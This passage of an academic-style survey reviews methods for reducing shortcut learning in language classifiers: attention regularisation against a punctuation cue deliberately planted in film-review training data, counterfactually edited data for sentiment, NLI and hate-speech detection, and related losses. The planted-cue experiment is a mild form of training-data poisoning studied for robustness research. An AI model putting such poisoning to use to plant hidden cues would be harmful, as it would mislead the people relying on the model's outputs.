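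### A strong planted cue

Human highlights worked better than random words as attention targets when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a shortcut in film reviews. They altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 reviews, changing every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews with the cue reversed and on unmodified reviews. The random targets never included exclamation or question marks, so neither kind of target directed attention to the cue.

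The table shows F1, averaged over three seeds, with squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa. The published squared-error results for DeBERTa are identical for highlights and random words, which is probably a reporting mistake.

| Model and attention target | 25% cue: reversed | 25% cue: unmodified | 50% cue: reversed | 50% cue: unmodified | 75% cue: reversed | 75% cue: unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
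| BERT, none | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT, random words | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT, highlights | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, highlights | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

BERT scored an F1 of 0.27, while guessing would give about 0.5, so it was still following the punctuation in most reviews. This happened even with highlights and with the cue in only a quarter of the training data.

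With the cue in 75% of the training reviews, BERT got almost every reversed review wrong. But on unmodified reviews, highlights raised its F1 to 0.83, compared with 0.57 for random words. BERT had apparently learned to recognise sentiment without the cue, but still followed the cue when it was present. Highlights would therefore help if the shortcut disappeared in new data, but hardly at all if it reversed. Highlights had an advantage on the unmodified reviews with four of the five attention losses, so the result doesn't depend on squared error.

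DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with. On reversed reviews at the 25% level, it scored 0.73 with highlights and 0.52 with random words, but the standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.34, so this difference could easily be due to chance. For both models, the reported standard deviations for the highlight runs are also identical at all three cue levels, which makes them hard to trust.

A larger *λ* made highlights more effective on the reversed reviews. Researchers could easily miss this because they usually choose *λ* by in-domain accuracy, which rewards a model for using the shortcut and can make a weak attention loss seem sufficient.

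Steering attention towards highlighted words should also make it easy to reduce a model's reliance on punctuation, since annotators have no reason to highlight it. But in natural language inference, annotators may well highlight the word "no", which would direct the model's attention to the shortcut.

### Does ruling out a wrong reason teach the right one?

In the planted-cue experiment, BERT learned a good reason for the label but kept using the bad one. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) discusses the opposite failure, in which a penalty removes a bad reason but the model doesn't learn a good one. For instance, a sentiment model penalized for using "horror" might use "script" or "minutes" instead, and nobody can list every bad reason in advance.

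They also give two reasons why a combined loss can fail. Measures of importance such as gradients may not reflect what the model uses, and the label loss and the explanation loss may push the weights in opposite directions. Their method alternates between the two losses. It first trains an image classifier on the labels, then adjusts one added layer so that the features of the whole image resemble those of the highlighted part alone.

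Each model was trained on one set of simple images and tested on another set with the same rule, to check whether it had learned that rule. In one experiment, the model learned to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones, and was then tested on plain triangles and circles. After training on 100 images, models averaged 62.3% with labels alone, 60.6% with the gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* and 81.3% with the new method. The new method's advantage was smaller with 1,000 images (84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6% respectively) and disappeared when nine-tenths of those images belonged to one class.

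This is good evidence that a gradient penalty can fail to teach the right rule, but it comes from small image classifiers. Pretraining already gives a language model some information about what "dull" means, so the model may need less help learning the right rule once "horror" is unavailable. The argument also applies less well to attention regularisation. Attention weights add up to 1, and the target specifies how to distribute them, so the loss encourages attention to the right words as well as penalising attention to the wrong ones. The concern about unreliable measures does apply, as Ferreira and colleagues found with last-layer attention.

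Tao and Shokri add that if researchers already know the shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using it. A short program could remove the planted punctuation by turning every mark back into a full stop, but deleting "no" from the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" would change the correct label.

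## Does training on crowdworkers' edits make models more robust?

A counterfactual edit breaks a spurious correlation while keeping the word that carries it, so the model needs only ordinary training on labels. In the first experiments, training on edited film reviews raised BERT's accuracy on other kinds of text by 4 to 5 points, but a later rerun found an average gain of about 1 point. In natural language inference, training on edits made BERT much more accurate on pairs with an edited premise and somewhat less accurate on unedited pairs.

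### How an edit cancels a correlation

Here are four invented reviews, each with an edit that reverses its label.

| Original | Label | Edit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull horror film | negative | A gripping horror film | positive |
| A tedious horror film | negative | A superb horror film | positive |
| A superb horror film | positive | A tedious horror film | negative |
| A gripping romantic film | positive | A dull romantic film | negative |

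In the originals, "horror" appears in two negative reviews and one positive one, so a classifier would treat it as weak evidence that a review is negative. The edits reverse these counts. Across all eight texts, "horror" appears three times with each label and "romantic" once with each, so neither word predicts the label any more. "Dull" still does, because both reviews that contain it are negative.

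The edits can cancel a shortcut such as "horror" even if nobody has noticed it, as long as the editors leave the word alone.

The cancellation depends on having similar numbers of originals and edits. If two-thirds of the "horror" reviews in a set of 19,000 originals are negative, adding 1,700 edits lowers that share only to 64%.

### Results on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on about 1,700 film reviews and their edited versions. The simplest, a linear SVM, labelled 80.0% of original test reviews correctly after training on the originals alone, but only 51.0% of edited ones. If it had relied entirely on words the editors left alone, it would have given both versions of a review the same label and scored 20% on the edits. The score of 51% suggests that it used a mixture of opinion words and shortcuts rather than just guessing.

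Training on the edits alone produced the reverse problem, with accuracy of 91.2% on edits but 58.3% on originals. Training on both gave 87.3% on edits and 83.7% on originals, and words like "horror" and "romantic" were no longer strong predictors.

The combined set is twice as large, so the fair comparison is with 3,400 originals. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Naive Bayes is another simple classifier based on word counts, the Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network, and ELMo is a pretrained model slightly older than BERT.

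| Classifier | 3,400 originals: tested on originals | 3,400 originals: tested on edits | 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits: tested on originals | 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits: tested on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 85.1 | 54.3 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 48.2 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| ELMo | 82.4 | 61.1 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

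The SVM and BERT lost 1.4 and 1.7 points on original reviews, while the other three models gained. With 488 test reviews, a score near 90% has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so the losses could be due to chance.

Collecting many more ordinary reviews did not solve the problem for the simple classifiers. With 19,000 originals, the SVM scored only 60.9% on edits, and naive Bayes fell to 42.8%. Adding the 1,700 edits to this larger set raised the SVM to 76.2%, well short of the 87.3% it reached with the small balanced set, which is consistent with the arithmetic for "horror". BERT rose from 88.3% to 93.9% on edits and stayed at 93.2% on originals. It had less to gain on edits because it already scored fairly well on them.

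The scores on edits probably overstate the improvement, because the training and test edits reflect the same editing habits. All five classifiers trained on the mixture did better on edits than on originals, by 3.6 to 10.5 points, so the edited reviews seem to be easier to classify. Editors who made a review positive most often inserted words such as "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". A model can learn these words from the training edits and do well on the test edits while still relying on the same shortcuts.

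Kaushik and colleagues also worried that a model might treat edited reviews differently. BERT can usually recognise them, so it could treat "horror" as a sign of negative sentiment in reviews that look original and of positive sentiment in reviews that look edited. In the set of eight reviews above, a model that distinguished original from edited reviews 77.3% of the time, as BERT did, could still label 59% of the "horror" reviews correctly from that word alone. The SVM can't do this because it gives each word a single weight.

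### Do the gains carry over to other kinds of text?

Reviews from other sources don't reflect the editors' habits. The next table shows accuracy after training on 3,400 originals, then accuracy after training on the mixture.

| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
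| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Training on the edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon. The largest gains went to naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM, which had no pretraining and so had to learn every opinion word from these reviews. New vocabulary in the edits could therefore explain part of their improvement.

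Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *PairCFR* with the same edits, training sets of equal size and ten random seeds, and found smaller gains for BERT. Training on the edits raised BERT's accuracy from 81.7% to 83.3% on Twitter and from 82.6% to 85.7% on short film-review snippets, but lowered it from 91.0% to 89.9% on Yelp and left it at 86.4% on Amazon. The average gain was 0.9 points for BERT and 0.5 for RoBERTa.

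The difference comes mostly from the models trained without edits. The earlier BERT scored 80.0% on Amazon after training on unedited reviews, 6 points below the new one. The two studies may have used different samples of Amazon reviews, but a weak baseline could account for most of the earlier study's 5-point gain. The rerun is better evidence for pretrained models because it averages over many seeds.

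### Natural language inference: which sentence to edit

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues combined 1,670 original pairs with 6,660 edited pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Training data | Original pairs | Rewritten premises | Rewritten hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
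| 3,300 premise edits | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 hypothesis edits | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

On rewritten premises, BERT trained on a mixture of 1,670 original pairs and 6,660 edited ones was 20 points more accurate than BERT trained on an equal number of originals, and 10 points more accurate than BERT trained on 500,000 originals. On rewritten hypotheses, the mixture beat an equal number of originals by only 3.5 points and did worse than the 500,000. On original pairs, its accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with an equal number of originals. Training on the 1,670 originals alone gave 72.2% accuracy on these pairs. Adding the 6,660 edits raised that by 1.3 points, while adding the same number of originals raised it by 5.6.

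Premise edits matter more because they put the same hypothesis under different labels. Suppose there are three original pairs, one for each label, and only the contradiction has "no" in its hypothesis. An editor rewrites the premise of that pair twice, so the same hypothesis also appears once as entailment and once as neutral. "No" then occurs once with each label, so the word alone no longer indicates which label is correct.

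Hypothesis edits can bring the correlation back. To turn the other two pairs into contradictions, an editor has to write two new hypotheses. If one of them contains "no", the word now appears in two contradictions, one entailment and one neutral pair, so half of the pairs with "no" are contradictions instead of a third.

A Bi-LSTM that read only hypotheses fits this pattern. Its accuracy on original pairs was 60.2% after training on 8,300 originals, 44.0% after training on the mixture, and 32.4% after training on the edits alone, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. In the example, removing the original contradiction would also leave "no" appearing once with each label.

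Training on the original examples plus only the premise edits should cancel the artifact most completely, but Kaushik and colleagues did not report that combination. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) follows the same logic but uses a language model to edit only the premise, so that a suspect phrase appears with two conflicting labels.

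BERT was also close to chance at telling edited NLI pairs from originals, so it is less likely to have applied one rule to originals and another to edits. But better accuracy on rewritten premises has mostly come with little or no gain on other NLI datasets.

### Training on the difference between the two versions

Ordinary training shuffles originals and edits together, which discards the information about which edit belongs to which original. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, proposed a loss that uses this information. If *x* is the vector for a negative review and *x′* the vector for its positive edit, then *d* = *x′* − *x* is the direction in which the text changed. The model's gradient, *g*, is the direction in which its score for "positive" rises fastest. Gradient supervision adds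 the following loss to the usual one:

*L_GS* = 1 − (*g*·*d*) / (‖*g*‖‖*d*‖)

It is zero when the two directions match.

Suppose a review has two features, opinion and genre, with values (−1, 1), and the edit changes them to (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0). A linear classifier's gradient is its weights. Equal weights of 1 give a loss of 1 − 1/√2 = 0.29, while a classifier that ignores genre has a loss of 0. The loss therefore penalizes reliance on genre within each pair, whereas simple mixing only cancels genre's effect on average across the dataset.

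Compared with simple mixing, gradient supervision raised accuracy from 82.0% to 83.8% on original film reviews and from 88.7% to 91.2% on edited ones. It also raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Amazon, 2.3 on Twitter and 1.4 on Yelp. However, the model simply averaged the vectors of at most 32 tokens per review, so it ignored word order and most of a long review.

As a control, Teney and colleagues applied the gradient supervision loss to random pairs of texts. On film reviews, accuracy dropped to about chance, which they took as confirmation that the real pairs supply useful information. Their NLI results are less convincing. On MultiNLI, simple mixing scored 42.4%, gradient supervision with real pairs 46.8% and gradient supervision with random pairs 45.7%, so random pairs produced three-quarters of the gain over simple mixing. Similarly, in attention regularisation, random words often work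 about as well as human highlights. The model trained without any edits scored 46.0%, so most of the gain from real pairs only recovered accuracy lost through mixing.

Gradient supervision also discourages a model from using evidence that editors leave unchanged. If an editor reverses the verdict on the script but keeps a complaint about the acting, the loss penalises the model for using that complaint. Gradient supervision could therefore make a model depend even more on the few words that editors changed.

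### Losses that keep the unedited evidence

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this narrow focus myopia. One review described a film as predictable but said that it "jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa gave the correct label, positive, a probability of 0.99 when trained on the original reviews, but labelled the review negative after training on edits. Fan and colleagues found that such errors tended to involve complex sentences, perhaps because editors usually change words and leave the sentence structure alone.

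They added two losses to correct this. One treats originals and edits as separate datasets and penalises the model if scaling its scores up or down would improve the fit to either. A model that relies on "horror" incurs this penalty, because relying on the word more helps on originals and hurts on edits. The other splits each text's vector into a part that affects the predicted label and a part that doesn't, and penalises differences between an original and its edit in the second part. With both losses, average accuracy on the snippets, Amazon and Yelp rose from 88.4% to 90.1% for BERT and from 91.6% to 93.0% for RoBERTa.

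Qiu and colleagues instead used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. They put each original in the same training batch as its edit. The edit differs from the original in only a few words, but the other texts with the opposite label differ from it in many ways, so including them should encourage the model to use more of the evidence.

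They compared all these methods on the same human edits. The table shows average accuracy on four other sentiment datasets and five other NLI test sets. Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back to get a paraphrase with the same label.

| Training | BERT, sentiment | RoBERTa, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
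| Originals and back-translations, contrastive loss | 85.8 | 89.3 | 52.4 | 65.9 |
| Originals and edits, simple mixing | 86.3 | 87.6 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| Gradient supervision | 86.6 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 65.1 |
| The two losses of Fan and colleagues | 86.3 | 89.0 | 54.8 | 64.7 |
| Paired batches, contrastive loss | 87.7 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

The contrastive method did best in every column, although Qiu and colleagues designed it and tuned two settings that simple mixing doesn't have. Gradient supervision helped BERT and RoBERTa slightly but lowered the sentiment average of T5, another pretrained model, from 88.1% to 86.2%.

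Most of the benefit for RoBERTa on sentiment came from the contrastive loss. Pairing alone raised the average from 87.6% to 87.8%, while the contrastive loss with shuffled edits raised it to 89.1%. With the contrastive loss and no human edits, RoBERTa reached 89.3%, which is better than simple mixing and only 0.6 points below the best result. The edits helped BERT more, and that last gap was 1.9 points.

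In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make the opposite edit, changing the shortcut and keeping the evidence for the label. When a model has to infer someone's occupation from a biography, for example, another language model writes versions with different names and pronouns, and the researchers average the first model's predictions. This requires no further training, and in many cases it performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data without the shortcut. But someone has to identify the shortcut in advance, whereas crowdworkers can reverse the sentiment of a film review without knowing what the shortcut is.

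## Why did edits fail to help on other tasks?

In natural language inference, models trained on crowdworkers' edits have generally been no more accurate on data from other sources than models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. In detecting sexism and hate speech, training on edits improved results on new data, but the models usually flagged more harmless posts that mention women or minorities. Much of the problem seems to be that editors keep making the same few kinds of change. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because edits to film reviews are at least as repetitive.

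### Edits against ordinary examples

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 NLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, about 1,700 originals and 6,600 edits. For comparison, they trained it on five samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and on the 1,700 originals alone. They ran each version 20 times with different settings and tested it on MultiNLI.

Median accuracy was higher with CAD than with the 1,700 originals alone, so the model learned something from the edits. But accuracy was no higher than with new, ordinary pairs.

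MultiNLI has the same negation shortcut as SNLI, so accuracy on it can't show whether a model has stopped using that shortcut. Huang and colleagues also used challenge sets, including one where every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", which adds a negation without changing the label. On that set, the model trained on CAD did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs, and even the one trained on the originals alone. On most other challenges, CAD and ordinary pairs gave similar results. On HANS, the models consistently scored below 3%, too low to show whether the edits had helped.

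Huang and colleagues suggest that minimal edits provide less variety. CAD contains 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, about 70% of the 60,200 in a comparable set of ordinary pairs. This understates the difference because CAD includes the original pairs, which are themselves ordinary. The originals contain 21,500 sequences, so the edits added 21,000. If 1,700 pairs from the ordinary set contain about as many sequences as the originals, the other 6,600 added 38,700, so an edit added roughly half as much new wording as a new pair.

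Editors were told to keep most of the wording, so this is partly a sign that they did. It matters more whether they also kept changing the same kinds of thing.

### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Joshi and He used automatic rules to sort the NLI edits into six types. The shares below come from their counts for the training data.

| Type of edit | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
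| Phrase replacement | "saw the director" becomes "had just met the director" | 40% |
| Word replacement | "swimming" becomes "running" | 23% |
| Insertion | "the man" becomes "the tall man" | 21% |
| Deletion | "the lazy person" becomes "the person" | 8% |
| Quantifier | "many children" becomes "three children" | 5% |
| Negation | "is fetching" becomes "is not fetching" | 3% |

They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. Only the three most common types had enough examples for this. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each test set combined original pairs with edits of one type. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

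| Tested on | Ordinary pairs | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacements | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertions | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Quantifiers | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negations | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletions | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on negation edits by 14.3 points. This fits Joshi and He's theory of incomplete edits, in which a model learns to ignore whatever editors leave unchanged. A model trained only on insertions may learn that added detail makes a hypothesis neutral, which doesn't help when the only change is a "not".

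The negation result is imprecise, because that test set has only 80 examples and a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The table's results also depend on which training examples the researchers drew. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples, training on word replacements or phrase replacements gave higher scores than training on ordinary pairs on all six test sets. On the insertion test set, for example, word replacements gave 74.0% and ordinary pairs 71.4%. Training on insertions still gave lower scores than ordinary pairs on four of the six, including negation edits (57.8% against 66.8%). The evidence of harm is therefore good for insertions but weak for word and phrase replacements.

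The harm also largely disappeared with a larger training set. A model trained on 7,000 pairs, a tenth of them insertions, scored 77.3% on negation edits, the same as the model trained without edits. The ordinary pairs apparently supplied the evidence that the insertions lacked.

Joshi and He got similar results from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with one type of edit and tested on other types. Accuracy rose in ten of twelve comparisons. The two exceptions came from training on negation edits, which lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by 2 to 3 points. But because these test sets all contained edited questions, some of the gains may come from familiarity with edited text.

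Joshi and He tested the effect of variety directly by keeping the NLI training set at 1,400 examples and adding edit types one at a time, starting with insertions alone. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added types, and with all six it was higher than with ordinary pairs, though this advantage holds only for small training sets.

This is the best evidence that variety matters, but the order of the types makes it harder to interpret. Insertions were the least useful type in the earlier experiment, so replacing some of them with almost any other type might have helped. Starting with phrase replacements would show whether variety helps even when the first type is useful.

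### How edits strengthened two shortcuts

Editors also reinforced shortcuts already in SNLI. Joshi and He found that contradiction, already the most common label for pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, was even more common for such pairs in the edited data. Entailment also became more common among pairs whose premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words.

The stronger link with negation affected the model's predictions. The table shows accuracy on two sets of MultiNLI examples in which negation is a misleading clue.

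| Test | Ordinary pairs | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses ending "and false is not true" | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Hypotheses that contain a negation but don't contradict the premise | 63.3% | 55.7% |

The second row is more useful because people wrote its hypotheses, and people don't normally end sentences with "and false is not true". The exact size of the drop is uncertain, since the standard deviations are around 4 points for three of the four scores. Huang and colleagues also found a drop on the same challenge set, but they used the same edited data.

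For word overlap, there is no such evidence of a change in behaviour. Models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right, so there was little room for CAD to lower accuracy further.

Premise edits should have weakened the negation shortcut, but new hypotheses can make it stronger than it was originally. Suppose *n* original pairs have a negation in the hypothesis, and 60% of them are contradictions. Two premise edits per pair bring the total to 3*n* pairs, a third of them contradictions. If editors also write *m* new contradictory hypotheses with a negation, the share of contradictions becomes (*n* + *m*)/(3*n* + *m*), which exceeds the original 60% when *m* is more than twice *n*.

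Editors had to write about 1,100 new contradictory hypotheses for this dataset. If few of the original hypotheses contained a negation, a modest habit of writing "no" would have been enough to strengthen the link between negation and contradiction. The edits could therefore weaken most hypothesis-only clues, as the experiments of Kaushik and colleagues suggest, while making negation a stronger one.

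### Sexism and hate speech

*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) compared edits on three tasks. The sentiment data came from the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. Crowdworkers had edited the sexism data, but only to turn sexist posts into non-sexist ones. Expert annotators had edited the hate speech data in both directions.

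All the training sets for a task were the same size. Edits made up half of the data for sentiment and hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The table shows BERT's macro F1 on unedited text. Macro F1 gives both labels equal weight.

| Task | Same source: no edits | Same source: edits | New source: no edits | New source: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
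| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Edits did help on new data here, most of all for sexism, though each task had only one new dataset. To see what had changed, Sen and colleagues looked at the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier. Without edits, these included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. With edits, the classifier gave more weight to emotional words for sentiment, words about gender for sexism and slurs for hate speech.

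Removing "football" is clearly an improvement, but a word about gender isn't sexist in itself. One original post was "Females should not commentate on sport", and the edit changed "Females" to "AI". A model could learn from this pair that the word "females" makes a post sexist. The original is sexist because it combines a reference to women with a demeaning claim about them, but the editor changed only the reference. Deleting "not" instead would have shown that "females" can appear in a harmless post.

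Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They took posts from other sources that mention gender or, for hate speech, other identities such as religion, and counted how many harmless ones the models flagged. They also used HateCheck, a set of short test cases designed to expose such mistakes. The table shows results for BERT.

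| Test | Harmless posts flagged: no edits | Harmless posts flagged: edits | Harmful posts caught: no edits | Harmful posts caught: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, new source | 16% | 37% | 36% | 67% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 43% | 59% |
| Hate speech, new source | 36% | 43% | 56% | 76% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 65% | 87% |

In the first three rows, the model trained on edits flagged more posts, both harmful and harmless. This may be partly because it was more likely to answer "sexist" or "hateful" in general, and a higher threshold for flagging a post might remove some of the false alarms. But that general tendency can't account for all of them. On posts from the original sexism source that contained gender words, edits raised the share of sexist posts caught by 8 points, from 83% to 91%, but raised the share of harmless posts flagged by 20 points, from 21%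 to 41%.

The false alarms matter because women and minorities often use these words when they describe or report abuse, and a moderation system with this fault could remove their posts.

Hate speech on HateCheck is the exception, possibly because of the kind of edit used. In the hate speech data, 55% of the edits changed an emotional word and 23% changed an identity term, while 79% of the edits in the sexism data changed a gender word. Sen and colleagues found that the model trained without edits wrongly flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as hateful, while the model trained on edits classified them correctly.

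A further experiment supports this explanation. Sen and colleagues trained models on data that was only one-fifth edited, using edits to gender or identity words, other edits, or an equal mix of the two. They tested the sexism models on posts from the original source that contained gender words. A linear classifier wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless posts after training on edits to gender words, 23% after other edits and 25% after the mix. The differences were smaller for BERT, at 29%, 27% and 25%. Training on edits to gender or identity words also produced the most false alarms on HateCheck for both tasks.

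Varied edits were not better on every measure. Sen and colleagues (2021) found that editing gender words raised F1 on new data the most for sexism detection, while a mix of edits worked best for hate speech. The edits that help most in catching sexist posts can also cause the most false alarms, which F1 alone would not show.

### Which explanation fits the results?

Repetition does harm in some of these experiments, but it doesn't explain why edits did better on sentiment. Sen and colleagues found that 98% of the edits to film reviews changed an emotional word. No single kind of change was as common in the other two tasks. The figure is high partly because reviews are long and editors changed several things in each, but even so, sentiment edits don't look more varied than the others.

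The tasks differ in how much of the relevant evidence the repeated edit covers. Words of praise and complaint carry most of the sentiment in a review, so changing them changes most of the evidence. In NLI, the label can depend on a number, a verb, a place or a "not". Changing any one of them is enough to change the label, so a minimal edit leaves the others as they were. Sexism is somewhere in between, since gender words are only part of the evidence. Repetition and the number of relevant features are therefore best treated as one explanation, which predicts harm only when editors repeatedly change a small part of the evidence.

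This account fits the insertion results and the false alarms well. It is less certain for MultiNLI, where the edits included all six types and the model still did no better than with ordinary pairs. There, a new pair may contain more information than an edited one.

Pretraining probably matters as well. When Joshi and He replaced ordinary SNLI pairs with CAD, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI went from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the noise, while RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. They suggest that RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, can already learn from the less common kinds of evidence in ordinary pairs. That would explain why replacing those pairs with edits lowered its accuracy more.

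Another possibility is that pretrained models already ignore weak shortcuts, so edits have little to remove. This is plausible for words like "horror", and it would explain why BERT gained little in the later rerun with film reviews. It does not explain the NLI results well, because RoBERTa still depended on most of the cues that Ravuru and Srivastava tested. The edits failed to remove that dependence and, in the case of negation, increased it.

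### Are edits still useful for testing?

Huang and colleagues argue that edits remain valuable as test data even if they are a poor use of a training budget. Training data needs to cover most of the evidence a task depends on, while a test can be useful even if it exposes only one fault. BERT's accuracy dropped sharply on rewritten premises, which is informative even if the rewrites contain only a few kinds of edit.

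Researchers still use human edits this way. *iFlip* (2026) and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) both train classifiers with edits written by language models and test them on edits written by people. The second paper treats the human edits as an out-of-domain test.

A good score on such a test can still be misleading. In Joshi and He's experiment, training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by over 4 points but made the model worse on most other edits. The model would have scored higher on a test set of mostly insertions. Reporting a separate score for each type of edit would avoid this problem, if the rare types have more than 80 examples.

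### Attempts to collect more varied data

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had 19 professional annotators write NLI hypotheses under five conditions, producing 8,500 training pairs for each. In two of these conditions, the annotators edited prefilled text to fit each label, starting from a copy of the premise in one and a similar sentence from Wikipedia in the other.

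Editing a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, so editing does not always strengthen it. But the ordinary method, in which annotators write hypotheses from scratch, produced the data that best prepared models for eight other language tasks. A dataset with fewer artifacts is therefore evidently not always better training data.

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested the expert guidance that Huang and colleagues had proposed, but had crowdworkers write new hypotheses instead of edits. The workers wrote NLI pairs in five weekly rounds. After each round, linguists looked for patterns in the data. They banned five to seven words that had become clues to a label and offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's content words or relying on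 background knowledge. A second group could also discuss the task with the linguists in a chatroom, and a third worked without guidance.

The guided workers produced harder and less predictable data. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the unguided pairs, 82% on the guided ones and 84% on those from the chatroom group. Hypothesis-only accuracy also grew more slowly from round to round when workers had guidance. But Parrish and colleagues found little difference on MultiNLI or ANLI between models trained on the three datasets. Guidance made each example 31% more expensive, or 59% with the chatroom.

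This is the most serious evidence against the idea that more variety would fix the problem. It isn't decisive, because workers attempted the optional challenges in only 29% of examples, or 21% in the chatroom group, and Parrish and colleagues think better pay would have raised those rates. The workers also wrote new sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how guidance would affect edits that reverse a label. An obvious next experiment is to give editors a quota for each of Joshi and He's six types and compare the results with unguided edits at the same cost.

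Gardner and colleagues recommend other ways to break writers' habits, such as showing them images instead of text or giving them random words to include. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (2024) guides a language model's edits using a theory from education research that people learn a concept by comparing examples that differ along chosen dimensions.

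Mixing edits from different sources may also add variety. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) combined human edits with edits from three language models. The mixture gave RoBERTa its best average results on new data for sexism, but human edits alone worked better for hate speech.

More recent methods use language models and specify in advance how the edits should vary. *SALAD* (2025) has a model make small changes to the words that most affect the label, to get a wider range of sentence patterns. For NLI, it only turns entailments into contradictions and the reverse, so it avoids some of the hardest distinctions, which involve neutral pairs. *iFlip* notes that changing the words that matter most to a classifier often misses the logical relation between the premise and hypothesis.

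*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) lists seven kinds of change for MultiNLI, including more or less word overlap, different uses of negation, irrelevant context and a switch between active and passive voice. Each is meant to keep the original label, and the method discards variants with inconsistent labels. The list guarantees variety and targets the two shortcuts that crowdworkers' edits made worse, but it covers only shortcuts researchers already know about.

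## Do written explanations teach models to avoid shortcuts?

Training a model to write an explanation along with its label has had small and inconsistent effects on its use of shortcuts that occur naturally in NLI data. The effects have been much larger for strong cues that researchers planted, at least in large models that write the explanation before the label. When the data has no strong shortcut, training with explanations often lowers accuracy.

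### Output, input or rule

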